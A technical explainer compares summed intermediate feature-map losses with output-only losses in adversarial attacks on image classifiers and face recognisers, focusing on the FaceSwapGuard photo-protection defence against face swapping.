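# Summed feature-map losses in adversarial attacks, compared with output-only losses

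## Adversarial perturbations, surrogate models and identity encoders

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a neural network fail. On an image, it is a faint layer of noise that people barely notice. Research on these perturbations took off in 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny input changes could alter a deep network's predictions (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, 2024). A perturbation can still work after the image is printed and viewed through a camera. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed a perturbed photo of a washing machine, and a phone's image-recognition app mislabeled it when they pointed the camera at the print.

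To make the noise, an attacker chooses a loss, a number that grows as the network does worse, and adjusts the pixels to raise it. Most methods compute the loss from the network's final output. Others add up how much the network's internal activations change at several layers, in the hope that the noise will also fool networks the attacker has never seen. Researchers have tried this in image classification, where failure means a wrong label, and in face protection, where failure means software no longer recognises the person in the photo. The two fields share an algorithm and much of their vocabulary.

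### The pixel budget and the sign-gradient method

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel value on the usual scale from 0 to 255. With ε = 16, a pixel value of 100 may end up anywhere between 84 and 116. Kurakin and colleagues used values of at most 16 in most of their experiments because people see such noise as slight, if they see it at all, and 16 is still the common setting in image classification. Many papers write it as 16/255 because they rescale pixel values from 0 to 1. Papers on faces often use a smaller budget. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) use ε = 9 in *FaceSwapGuard*, a tool that perturbs personal photos to defeat face swapping, and concede that some of the noise may still be visible.

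The standard algorithm repeats a simple step:

1. Start from the clean image.
2. Run the current image through the network, compute the loss, and work backwards to its gradient, which tells for each pixel whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel by the same small step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Pull back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value or left the 0–255 range, then return to step 2 until the planned number of steps is done.

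In symbols, with x the clean image, x_t the image after t steps and L the loss:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_t} L(x_t))\big)$$

Kurakin and colleagues called this the basic iterative method (BIM). Others call it I-FGSM because it iterates the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 20 at ε = 16.

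Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) describe the clipping as a projection back onto the set of allowed images in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and they start from random points in that set. They ran the search from 100,000 such points for each of several test images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, so the starting point made almost no difference to the final loss on those small benchmark images.

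The update rule is the same whichever loss is used for L. An attacker can therefore replace one loss with another without changing the rest of the procedure, which makes a fair comparison between losses possible.

### Surrogate models, target models and overfitting

The method needs gradients, which are computed using the network's parameters. In the white-box setting, the attacker has those parameters. In the black-box setting, the attacker does not, though authors differ on whether the term still applies when the attacker can query the network and see its outputs. Zhang and colleagues call that case grey-box.

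When the target model's internals are unknown, an attacker cannot compute its gradients directly, so they compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, a network they have access to, and then try it on the target. Transferability is how often such perturbations succeed on the target.

A perturbation computed on a surrogate model often fails to fool other models, and a more thorough search can make this worse. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) computed perturbations on one image classifier, Inception v3, and tested them on another, Inception v4. The one-step method fooled the surrogate on 72.3% of images and Inception v4 on 28.2%. The iterative method fooled the surrogate every time but Inception v4 only 22.8% of the time. They suggest that the iterative search climbs greedily into a poor local maximum of the loss that is specific to the surrogate,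 and so overfits to that model. When they guided each step by an accumulated average of past gradients (momentum), the rate for Inception v4 rose to 48.8%, and the attack still fooled the surrogate every time.

The gap between an attack's success on the surrogate and on the target widens as their architectures differ more. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a benchmark of more than a hundred transfer methods, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran plain I-FGSM for ten steps at ε = 16 on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The perturbed images fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, the older convolutional network VGG-16 36.5% of the time, and ViT, a transformer, 7.5% of the time.

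Attacks on face recognisers overfit in a similar way. In *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples*, Li and Shao (2025) mapped which parts of a face most affect the output of several recognition networks and found that these regions differ between networks. An attack on one network mostly destroys the facial features that network relies on, which may not matter to other networks.

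Why perturbations transfer between networks is still an open question. Zhang and colleagues collect several hypotheses, including that separately trained networks learn similar features, that they draw similar decision boundaries, and that they are vulnerable in overlapping directions. The first hypothesis is the natural reason to attack internal activations, because if networks share intermediate features, disrupting those features in one network is more likely to affect others.

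### Layers, feature maps and embeddings

A deep network processes an image in stages, called layers, each of which takes the numbers produced by the one before. The array of activations that a layer produces for a given input is its feature map. One version of FaceNet, the face-recognition network that Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin introduced in *FaceNet* (2015), shows how the arrays change shape with depth:

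| Stage | Size of the array | Count of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Input photo | 220 × 220 × 3 | 145,200 |
| After the first convolution | 110 × 110 × 64 | 774,400 |
| After the third | 28 × 28 × 384 | 301,056 |
| After the last convolution | 14 × 14 × 256 | 50,176 |
| After the final pooling | 7 × 7 × 256 | 12,544 |
| Embedding | 128 | 128 |

The first two numbers in each size are the dimensions of a grid laid over the photo, and the third is the number of values at each grid position. As the grid gets coarser, each position covers a larger patch of the face, and the last layers discard the positions entirely.

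An identity encoder is a network that turns a face image into a vector, called an embedding. Embeddings should be close together for photos of the same person and far apart for photos of different people. FaceNet learns this directly from triplets of photos, two of the same person and one of someone else. Training pulls the embeddings of the first two together and pushes the third at least a set margin further away. A system decides whether two photos match by comparing the distance between their embeddings with a threshold.

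ArcFace and CosFace, the other two encoders that recur in this literature, are first trained as classifiers to identify the people in a large photo collection. Both use a margin to make this task harder. *CosFace* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) subtracts the margin from the cosine similarity between a face and its correct class, so the correct class must outscore the others by at least that much. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) adds the margin to the angle instead. After training, engineers discard the classification layer, because most faces a deployed system encounters are not in the training collection, and use the rest of the network as the encoder. ArcFace outputs 512 numbers for a face crop of 112 × 112 pixels.

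### Two output-only losses, and the trouble with "feature-level"

An output-only loss uses nothing but the last thing a network produces. For a classifier that is a set of class probabilities, and the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class y:

$$L_{CE}(x') = -\log p(y \mid x')$$

The cross-entropy loss is about 0.1 when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when that probability is 0.01. An untargeted attack raises this loss, and any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy for a chosen wrong class.

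An identity encoder has no class scores in use, so the attacker measures how far the embedding has moved. FaceSwapGuard starts from this form, where E is the encoder, x the original photo and x′ the perturbed one, before it extends the same distance to earlier layers:

$$L_{emb}(x') = 1 - \cos\big(E(x'), E(x)\big) + \mathrm{mse}\big(E(x'), E(x)\big)$$

The cosine term depends on the angle between the two vectors, while the mean squared error (mse) also depends on their lengths. The search needs a random start because the two embeddings are identical at the clean photo. The distance is at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero and gives the search no direction to follow.

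Face papers often call this second loss "feature-level", which has led to misleading comparisons. Zhong and Deng (2020), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, compare "label-level" attacks, which use cross-entropy, with "feature-level" attacks, which use the distance between embeddings. They tried to make each of 10,000 pairs of photos of different people pass as the same person at ε = 10. With one encoder as surrogate and another, trained on different photos, as target, the iterative cross-entropy attack succeeded on 31.92% of pairs and the embedding attack on 65.95%. They suggest that encoders agree more in their embedding spaces than in their lists of training identities. The result is a good reason to drop cross-entropy when attacking face recognisers, but it isn't evidence for using intermediate layers, because both losses are computed only from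 the end of the network.

Li and Shao instead call the embedding distance "output-level" and use "feature-level" for the feature maps of a middle layer. In FaceSwapGuard, "feature-level" describes a type of face-swapping program. Luo, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ID-Eraser*, use the term for a defence that alters the embedding and has a second network redraw the photo to match the altered embedding. A reader comparing results across these papers has to check which activations enter the loss rather than rely on the label.

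### How a face swap takes an identity

A face-swapping program uses two photos. The source photo supplies the identity, and the other, known in the literature as the target image, supplies the pose, expression, lighting and background. "Recipient photo" is a less confusing name for the target image, which has nothing to do with a target model.

*FaceShifter* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2019) feeds the source photo to a pretrained face-recognition network and uses the last vector before the final layer as the identity embedding. A separate encoder extracts the attributes of the recipient photo, and a generator combines the two into a new face. One training penalty is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the swapped face and the source, so the generator learns to produce a face that a recogniser would match to the source. According to the survey *Facke* (2022), SimSwap, a widely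 used program from 2020, also takes an identity vector from a pretrained extractor and injects it into the features of the recipient's face. *NullSwap* (2025) describes later programs as following the same pipeline. Luo and colleagues list eight swapping models, the newest from 2025, and find a separate identity-extraction module in every one.

Swapped faces can fool face-recognition systems. Wang, Li and colleagues combined 100 source photos with 10 recipient photos to make 1,000 swapped faces with each of two programs, FaceShifter and SimSwap. Three academic recognisers and three commercial face-verification services compared each swapped face with its source and matched between 81.3% and 99.9% of them, depending on the program and the recogniser or service. An impostor could use such images to pass an identity check or to put a real person into an invented scene.

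Someone who posts a photo cannot control what software a stranger runs on it, but can alter the photo first. If a perturbation moves the photo's embedding far enough from the original, a program that generates a face from that embedding will produce one that no longer resembles the victim. This reverses the usual roles, because the defender computes the adversarial perturbation. The surrogate is a public face recogniser such as ArcFace or FaceNet, and the target is the encoder inside whatever program the stranger uses.

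Luo and colleagues argue for protecting the source photo, because an attacker who holds it can paste the face onto any number of unprotected pictures. Some earlier defences protected the recipient photo instead, which does not prevent this. Visibly distorting the output is not enough either. Wang, Li and colleagues tested an older defence that does this on two face-editing programs, with full access to both, and commercial services still matched over 93% of the distorted faces to the original person.

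Luo and colleagues go further and doubt that pixel noise can work at all, arguing that modern identity encoders return almost the same vector after small pixel changes. That is plausible for noise designed to spoil a generator's image, but as a general claim it is hard to reconcile with Zhong and Deng's result. Their noise, aimed at the embedding and kept within a budget of 10, pushed about two thirds of pairs past the match threshold of an encoder the attacker had not used.

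### How experiments score an attack

Four measures recur in the experiments on classifiers and faces.

| Measure | What it counts | A stronger perturbation makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after attack | Perturbed images that the target model still labels correctly | fall |
| Error rate | Perturbed images that the target model labels wrongly | rise |
| Targeted success rate | Attacks that make the target model output one chosen wrong class | rise |
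| Face match rate | Pairs of faces that a recogniser judges to show the same person | fall, when the aim is protection |

The first two add up to 100%, and which one a paper reports is a matter of habit. Many papers call the error rate the attack success rate, but the denominator varies. Wang, Ge and colleagues count every perturbed image. The fooling rate defined in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) counts only images that had already fooled the surrogate. The two definitions give nearly the same result for a strong iterative attack. But one-step FGSM on ResNet-50 fools its own surrogate only 49.2% of the time in the 2026 benchmark, so the stricter definition excludes about half the images.

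It is much harder for a targeted attack than an untargeted one to succeed on an unseen model, because the model must make one particular mistake rather than any mistake. The same benchmark allows 300 steps for targeted attacks and 10 for untargeted ones.

The face match rate, as FaceSwapGuard uses it, is the share of N swapped faces whose embedding lies within a threshold T of the source photo's embedding:

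$$\mathrm{FMR} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,\lVert F(x_g^i) - F(x_s^i)\rVert < T\,\Big]$$

F is the recogniser used for scoring, x_g is a swapped face and x_s is its source, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The score therefore depends on two unseen networks, the encoder inside the swapping program and the recogniser F. It also depends on the threshold, which Zhong and Deng set so that a recogniser wrongly accepts one pair of strangers in a thousand. A higher "hit rate" in their work means a more successful attack, because they were trying to make strangers match, whereas protection aims to lower the match rate. Without any protection, CosFace matched 81.3% of SimSwap's faces to their sources and the commercial service Face++ matched 99.9%, so the same match rate after protection would be a larger drop for Face++ than for CosFace.

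## The summed feature loss, term by term

FaceSwapGuard's full objective adds up the same distance at several layers, and the embedding distance is only its last term. Wang, Li and colleagues call the addition an intermediate feature map loss. To protect a photo x_s, they search for the altered photo x_p that solves

$$\max_{x_p}\ \sum_{i=k}^{K} D\big(F_i(\mathrm{Trans}(x_p)\odot M),\ F_i(x_s\odot M)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x_p-x_s\rVert_\infty<\varepsilon$$

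where D is the distance already used for the embedding, now applied to any two arrays of activations u and v:

$$D(u,v)=\big(1-\cos(u,v)\big)+\mathrm{mse}(u,v)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x_s, x_p | The original photo and its protected copy |
| F | The surrogate identity encoder, either ArcFace or FaceNet |
| F_i | The feature map of layer i; F_K is the embedding |
| k, K | The starting layer and the last layer |
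| M | A mask that is 1 on the face and 0 elsewhere |
| ⊙ | Pixel-by-pixel multiplication, which blanks out everything outside the mask |
| Trans | A random blur, crop and resize |
| ‖·‖∞ | The largest change to any single pixel |

Summing feature distances over layers is an older technique, and the sum is usually minimised. Engineers who train image generators minimise it so that the output resembles a reference picture. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2022) describes this practice, commonly called perceptual loss. FaceSwapGuard instead maximises the sum, which it computes inside a face recogniser.

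### The output-only loss as a special case

If the starting layer is the last layer, k = K, the sum has a single term:

$$D\big(F_K(\mathrm{Trans}(x_p)\odot M),\ F_K(x_s\odot M)\big)$$

Since F_K is the embedding, this is the previous section's output-only loss with a mask and a random transformation added. Wang and colleagues first write the one-layer version with E, the encoder inside the swapping program, and replace E with F when they use a surrogate.

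Lowering k by one adds a layer to the sum. An experimenter can therefore compare the two losses by changing k and keeping the surrogate, budget, mask and transformations fixed. Wang and colleagues ran such a comparison, and adding the earlier layers lowered the face match rate in most cases.

### One pass through the algorithm

The search is projected gradient descent with a few additions for faces:

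1. Add random noise within the budget ε to x_s. The result is the first x_p.
2. Pad the face mask by a small random margin to get this step's mask, M_j.
3. Blur x_p with a Gaussian kernel 3, 5 or 7 pixels wide and a random strength (sigma) between 0.1 and 3.0. Then crop a patch and rescale it by a random factor between 0.25 and 4.
4. Multiply the transformed photo by M_j, and do the same to the untouched x_s.
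5. Run both through the surrogate, compute D at every layer from k to K and add up the results.
6. Take the usual sign step on x_p, clip the result to the budget and the valid pixel range, and go back to step 2.

The random start in step 1 moves the search away from the clean photo, where the gradient is zero. Using a different reference photo also avoids this problem. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) attacks face recognisers by pushing a photo's embedding away from that of another photo of the same person, so the distance is above zero from the start. FaceSwapGuard's transformation has a similar effect, because a blurred and cropped copy of x_s already produces different feature maps from x_s. The random start matters most when the transformation is switched off.

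The transformation comes from Yang, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Defending against GAN-based Deepfake Attacks via Transformation-aware Adversarial Faces*. They wanted to spoil deepfake programs trained on a victim's photos, but found that ordinary adversarial noise did not work well enough because training pipelines resize, crop and warp each photo, which weakens the noise. They therefore put random versions of those operations inside the search loop, so that the noise has to work after many different distortions. Every operation must be differentiable, because the gradient must pass back through it to the original pixels.

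Their loss was a single score from the part of the deepfake model that judges whether a face is real. FaceSwapGuard instead compares the transformed photo with an untransformed one, position by position at the intermediate layers, which makes cropping harder to handle.

The random padding of the mask accounts for differences in how tightly face detectors frame a face. Wang and colleagues use the same padded mask for both photos and apply it after the transformation, so a crop can move part of the face out from under it. Pixels that never fall under the mask receive no gradient, so if the starting noise covers the whole photo, they keep that noise.

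### The starting layer, the weights and other missing settings

Wang and colleagues do not give a value for k, and they define it in two ways. In their introduction, k is a count ("the last k layers"), but in their method section it is the first layer in the sum. For an encoder of 50 layers, k = 5 would mean summing five layers under the first definition and 46 under the second. They also write that they use the last few layers, which suggests a short sum.

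They do not define a layer either. They cite *RobFR* for their choice of surrogates, and the ArcFace model in that benchmark is a residual network, whose blocks each contain several convolutions. Counting convolutions would give a different K than counting blocks, and "the last three layers" could be a small part of the network or most of its second half.

The formula contains no layer weights, so every distance has a coefficient of 1 in the sum. Wang and colleagues report the budget, the surrogates and the ranges of the random transformations, but not the step size α or the number of iterations, which someone rebuilding the defence would have to guess.

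The cosine is also ambiguous, because Wang and colleagues define D for "two feature vectors" but the feature map of a convolutional layer is a three-dimensional array. One could flatten the array into a vector and compute a single cosine, which gives the most weight to the grid positions with the strongest activations, or compute a cosine at each grid position and average them, which gives every patch of the face equal weight.

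Other defences that sum several losses balance them more carefully. *NullSwap* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues) trains a network to cloak faces against ArcFace and FaceNet together, using only the cosine similarity of their embeddings. It recomputes the weight of each encoder's loss during training, giving less weight to a loss that has fluctuated over the last 30 iterations and more to one that is improving slowly. *NullSwap* sums over encoders and FaceSwapGuard sums over layers, but in both, one term can dominate the search.

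### How much each layer counts

In FaceSwapGuard, that risk comes from the squared-error term of D, which has no upper limit and depends on the scale of the activations. The cosine term is safe because 1 − cos lies between 0 and 2 whatever their size.

At the embedding it hardly counts. Schroff and colleagues constrain FaceNet's embedding to length 1, and Deng and colleagues rescale ArcFace's 512 numbers to a fixed length in training. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance follows from the cosine:

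$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = 2-2\cos(u,v)$$

Yang, Yang and colleagues use this identity to convert match thresholds from one measure to the other. The mean squared error divides the squared distance by the number of entries. That is also the default behaviour of PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.mse_loss*, the standard function for it in a widely used deep-learning library. For a 512-number embedding, then:

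$$\mathrm{mse}(u,v)=\frac{2-2\cos(u,v)}{512}=\frac{1-\cos(u,v)}{256}$$

The total distance is (1 − cos) × (1 + 1/256). The squared-error term makes the distance 0.4% larger and does not change the direction of its gradient. With a 128-dimensional embedding, such as FaceNet's original one, the fraction 1/256 becomes 1/64, still under 2%.

The *RobFR* benchmark provides a realistic value for the formula. Its ArcFace model treats two photos as different people when the squared distance between their embeddings exceeds 1.432, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.284. At that threshold, the cosine term is 0.716 and the squared-error term is 0.0028.

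Intermediate maps, unlike the embedding, are not constrained to length 1. In a vector of 512 numbers with length 1, a typical entry is about 0.04 in size. Activations in the middle of a network can be many times larger, and the error grows with the square of the difference. The table compares this term for a single intermediate map with the largest distance the embedding can contribute, 2.008, which occurs only if the embedding points in exactly the opposite direction. The differences in the table are illustrative, not measured from any encoder.

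| Typical difference between clean and perturbed activations | Squared-error term for that map | Share of the embedding's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 199% |

A map whose activations differ by about 2 adds about 4 to the sum, twice the most the embedding could add. At the match threshold of *RobFR*'s ArcFace model, where the embedding's distance is 0.719, the same map adds more than five times as much as the embedding. With several such layers, the embedding would make up a very small share of the sum.

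These figures assume that the squared error is averaged. If it were summed, a 14 × 14 × 256 feature map whose activations each differ by 2 would add about 200,000 to the loss.

The search follows the gradient of the sum, so a term's large value matters only if its gradient is also large. This is true of the squared error, because multiplying a layer's activations by 10 multiplies both the squared error and its gradient by 100, while the cosine term stays the same. The sign step then moves each pixel either up or down, depending on the sign of the summed gradient. Suppose that brightening one pixel slightly would raise the embedding's distance by 0.01 and lower a middle layer's distance by 0.03. The sum would fall by 0.02, so the algorithm darkens the pixel, and the embedding moves less than it could have.

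The scale of a layer is also partly arbitrary. Multiplying one layer's activations by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 would not change the encoder's embeddings, but it would change the noise the attack produces.

A dominant middle layer may help if it holds the features that other encoders share. But nobody has chosen how much weight it gets. Starting the sum one layer earlier could change a loss dominated by the embedding into one dominated by a single intermediate map, and a reader couldn't tell from the formula.

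The calculation for the embedding changes if the surrogate's code returns the raw vector and leaves the rescaling to a later step. This could easily happen, because Deng and colleagues' pseudocode rescales the vector at the start of the training loss, after the network's last layer. For two raw vectors of equal length r, the squared error is r²(1 − cos)/256, which matches the cosine term when r = 16.

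Raw lengths also differ between photos. *AdaFace* (2022), which introduced a later method for training face recognisers, found that the length of the raw vector correlates with image quality, for encoders trained with ArcFace's loss as well as its own. FaceSwapGuard's random blur lowers image quality, so it could add some distance by changing the vector's length without turning the vector towards a different person.

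Researchers who combine layers for other purposes routinely normalise them. *A study of deep perceptual metrics for image quality assessment* (2022) calls normalisation essential because values vary in magnitude between feature maps, and compares dividing by the map's overall size with rescaling every value to between 0 and 1. LPIPS, a widely used measure of how different two images look, also normalises. *E-LPIPS* (2019) describes it as scaling the activations at each grid position to length 1, applying learned weights and averaging the squared differences over positions before summing over layers. Wang and colleagues use LPIPS to score how different their swapped faces look, although their own loss does not normalise the feature maps.

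Some attack papers normalise too. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) divides each layer's feature change by the size of the clean map. *SRAP* (Cho, Ko and Kang, 2026), a face-swap defence, supplements its embedding loss with a loss on the features of an image autoencoder. It normalises those features channel by channel and gives the added term its own weight.

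### Cropping and misaligned feature maps

The random crop adds a different kind of distance, caused by misalignment. A feature map roughly preserves the photo's layout, and D compares the two maps position by position. FaceSwapGuard crops and rescales x_p but not x_s, so the same position can cover different parts of the face in the two maps.

On a 14 × 14 feature map, cropping a photo to the top-left 80% of its width and height and stretching it back to full size moves whatever was at column 8 to column 10. If that was the edge of an eye, the loss now compares it with a piece of cheek. The distance is therefore large even if x_p and x_s are the same photo, and it is unrelated to the person's identity.

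Ghildyal and Liu measured how sensitive multi-layer feature distances are to much smaller shifts. When they showed people an image and a copy shifted by one pixel, 80.7% of answers were that the two were the same. Ghildyal and Liu then used LPIPS to decide which of two distorted versions of an image was closer to the original. Shifting the distorted versions by one pixel reversed the decision in 2.81% of samples at 256 × 256 pixels and 6.79% at 64 × 64. Shifting them by three pixels reversed it in 3.84% and 9.70%, respectively.

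Those are modest rates for tiny shifts, measured in networks trained to classify objects. When Ghildyal and Liu rebuilt the network to tolerate shifts, the one-pixel rate at the larger size fell to between 0.57% and 0.66%. But FaceSwapGuard's crops can move features much further than one pixel, and its loss does not allow for misalignment at any layer.

Misalignment changes the gradient, whereas a constant amount of extra distance would not and so would do no harm. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the difference between the two maps, so after a crop the algorithm pushes activations further along whatever difference the crop has created, even where it compares an eye with a cheek. Using new random crops at every step should make some of these pushes cancel out over a run. Misalignment affects the embedding less, because its numbers no longer correspond to places in the photo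 and because the encoder is trained to give the same person similar vectors under different framings.

An obvious alternative is to apply the same random transformation to both photos:

$$\sum_{i=k}^{K} D\big(F_i(\mathrm{Trans}(x_p)\odot M),\ F_i(\mathrm{Trans}(x_s)\odot M)\big)$$

If the two photos were transformed together, their feature maps would line up, and any distance left would come from the noise. The search would again depend on the random start. Wang and colleagues' ablations remove the transformation, the intermediate layers, or both. None transforms the two photos together, so the ablations do not measure how much of the summed distance comes from misalignment.

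### A toy example with two targets

Even with the scales fixed and the maps aligned, whether attacks using the summed loss transfer better than attacks using the output-only loss would still depend on how the target models use the extra features. A toy example with invented numbers shows this dependence.

The "photo" has two pixels, and the attacker may change them by a and b, each between −1 and 1. The clean photo is a = b = 0. All three models are simple formulas:

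- The surrogate computes two intermediate features, 2a and 3b, but its output is only 2a.
- Target A outputs 2a + 3b.
- Target B outputs 2a − 3b.

The surrogate thus computes a feature from b that its own output does not use. Both targets use it, with opposite signs. To keep the arithmetic short, the losses here are squared distances without the cosine term:

$$L_{out}=(2a)^2=4a^2$$

$$L_{sum}=(2a)^2+(3b)^2+(2a)^2=8a^2+9b^2$$

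If the search starts at a = 0.1, b = −0.05 with a step size of 0.25, the gradient of the summed loss is 16a = 1.6 for the first pixel and 18b = −0.9 for the second, so the algorithm raises a and lowers b. The signs stay the same at every later step, and after four steps both pixels have hit their limits and the perturbation is (1, −1). If b had started at +0.05, the perturbation would have ended at (1, 1). The squared distance grows equally in both directions, so the direction b moves depends only on the random start.

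For the output-only loss, the gradient for b is zero. The first pixel rises to 1 and the second stays where it started, so the result is (1, 0) apart from the small leftover noise. If a starts out negative, every perturbation has its signs reversed and moves the targets just as far.

A target fails when its output moves by more than some threshold:

| Loss | Perturbation (a, b) | Movement of A | Movement of B | Fooled at threshold 3 | Fooled at threshold 1.5 |
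|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-only | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | Neither | Both |
| Summed | (1, 1) | 5 | 1 | A | A |
| Summed | (1, −1) | 1 | 5 | B | B |

With a threshold of 3, the summed loss fools one target and the output-only loss fools none. With a threshold of 1.5, the summed loss fools one and the output-only loss fools both. Over many random starts, the summed loss would fool each target half the time at either threshold, while the output-only loss would never fool them at 3 and always fool them at 1.5. An experimenter who tested only one threshold could therefore conclude that either loss is better, depending on the threshold.

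Across the 15 public models in *RobFR*, the squared distance at which two photos stop matching ranges from 1.083 to 1.683, equivalent to cosine similarities from about 0.46 down to 0.16. So an embedding that has moved far enough to escape one model may still match under another.

Weighting the layers would not fix the summed loss in this example. The output-only loss has no gradient for b, and the sign step discards the size of the gradient, so even a tiny positive weight on the intermediate features pushes b to its limit. Changing b also does not reduce how much the attacker can change other pixels, since the budget applies to each pixel separately. Weights make a difference when layers push the same pixel in opposite directions, which does not happen in this example.

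The outcome changes if the targets agree. If both output 2a + 3b, the summed loss moves both by 5 or both by 1, depending on the start, so at a threshold of 3 it fools both or neither. An attacker who knew the right sign for b would move both by 5 every time. If both targets output 2a, changing b has no effect on them, and the two losses do equally well. The case for adding earlier layers therefore requires evidence that those layers are informative, that other encoders use the same features, and that the search pushes those features in a direction the other encoders also respond to.

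## Why the last layers are said to carry identity

Wang and colleagues use the last few layers of the encoder in FaceSwapGuard because, they write, these layers "capture high-level identity semantics". They cite a design choice in SimSwap, a face-swapping program, as support. SimSwap adapted its loss from pix2pixHD, which turns a map of labelled regions (road, car, tree) into a realistic image. Neither of these older losses compares the layers of a face recogniser or aims to change an identity.

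### From pix2pixHD to SimSwap

Both programs are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two networks against each other. A generator produces images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real photos. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis and Semantic Manipulation with Conditional GANs*, the paper that introduced pix2pixHD, added a feature matching loss to this contest. For a label map s, its real photo x and the generator's image G(s), the loss is

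$$L_{FM}=\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{N_i}\big\lVert \mathrm{Dis}_i(s,x)-\mathrm{Dis}_i(s,G(s))\big\rVert_1$$

Here Dis_i is the feature map of the discriminator's layer i, N_i is the number of entries in that map, and the bars denote the sum of absolute differences. 𝔼 is the average over the training pairs, and the sum runs over all K layers of the discriminator. The loss stabilizes training because the generator has to reproduce the statistics of natural images at several scales.

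pix2pixHD can match every layer because each label map comes with a real photo that shows the right answer. A face swap has no such photo, since nobody has a picture of the source person with the recipient's exact expression, pose and lighting. SimSwap therefore compares the swapped face x_g with the recipient photo x_r and leaves out the first layers. *Facke*, whose authors rebuilt SimSwap, gives the formula for this "weak feature matching", rewritten here with k as the first layer counted:

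$$L_{wFM}=\sum_{i=k}^{K}\frac{1}{N_i}\big\lVert \mathrm{Dis}_i(x_g)-\mathrm{Dis}_i(x_r)\big\rVert_1$$

The early layers respond to detailed texture. If the generator had to match them, it would copy the recipient's texture into the result and could copy the recipient's identity too. Matching only the later layers preserves attributes such as expression and pose without constraining fine detail.

### Does the choice carry over to an identity encoder?

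FaceSwapGuard keeps the shape of SimSwap's formula and changes almost everything else:

| | pix2pixHD | SimSwap | FaceSwapGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that supplies the layers | Discriminator | Discriminator | Face recogniser |
| Layers in the sum | All | Last few | Last few |
| Images compared | Generated image and real photo | Swapped face and recipient photo | Protected photo and original |
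| Direction | Minimise | Minimise | Maximise |
| Purpose | Stable training | Keep the recipient's expression and pose | Remove the source's identity |

SimSwap's feature-matching loss pulls the swapped face towards the recipient photo, which shows the person whose identity the swap must replace. If the discriminator's late layers held much identity, this loss would work against the swap. The identity comes from a separate loss on the identity vectors, like FaceShifter's, and the version in *Facke* gives that loss three times the weight of feature matching. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) describe the discriminator's layers in the same way in *StyleSwap*, where they reuse weak feature matching and credit it with preserving expression and some low-level attributes.

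SimSwap is thus evidence that late layers hold high-level content, but in its case that content is mostly not identity. The content of a late layer depends on what its network learned to do. A discriminator learns to judge whether a face looks real, while an identity encoder learns to tell people apart. FaceSwapGuard's assumption is plausible because its surrogate is an identity encoder, which is a better argument than the SimSwap precedent.

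An experiment by Vu, Do and colleagues (2022), in *Face Swapping as A Simple Arithmetic Operation*, shows the cost of matching a recipient's features too closely. Their program builds the swapped face with StyleGAN2, a pretrained generator that starts from a 4 × 4 grid and enlarges it in stages to 1024 × 1024. One of their training losses pulls a single feature map inside the generator towards the map for the recipient's face. They tried three different maps and kept the weights of all the losses fixed:

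| Feature map matched | Identity similarity to the source | Expression error | Pose error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 0.56 | 7.75 | 8.29 |
| 32 × 32 | 0.49 | 5.01 | 4.54 |
| 64 × 64 | 0.46 | 4.00 | 3.43 |

Identity similarity is the cosine between ArcFace embeddings. The expression and pose errors measure how far the swapped face departs from the recipient's expression and pose. Matching the deepest of the three maps more than halved the pose error and lowered identity similarity by 0.10. Vu and colleagues expected this, since a deeper match forces the whole code for the swapped face closer to the recipient's.

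The word "deeper" can mislead here, because a generator's maps become finer and closer to the finished picture with depth, while a recogniser's become coarser and further from it. The 64 × 64 map is about as detailed as an early layer of a discriminator. The experiment therefore supports SimSwap's decision to drop the early, detailed layers, but it doesn't establish that depth itself brings identity.

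### What training does to a face recogniser's layers

Training a face recogniser pulls the embeddings of one person's photos together, even when the photos differ in pose and lighting. The network therefore has to discount those differences somewhere between the pixels and the embedding. The loss acts directly only on the embedding, so earlier layers change only as far as that improves the embedding.

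*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) measured this effect in classifiers. Alain and Bengio trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, on the activations of individual layers while keeping the network frozen. They found that the classes the network was trained on became steadily easier to separate with depth, and they attribute this entirely to the demand that training places on the last layer.

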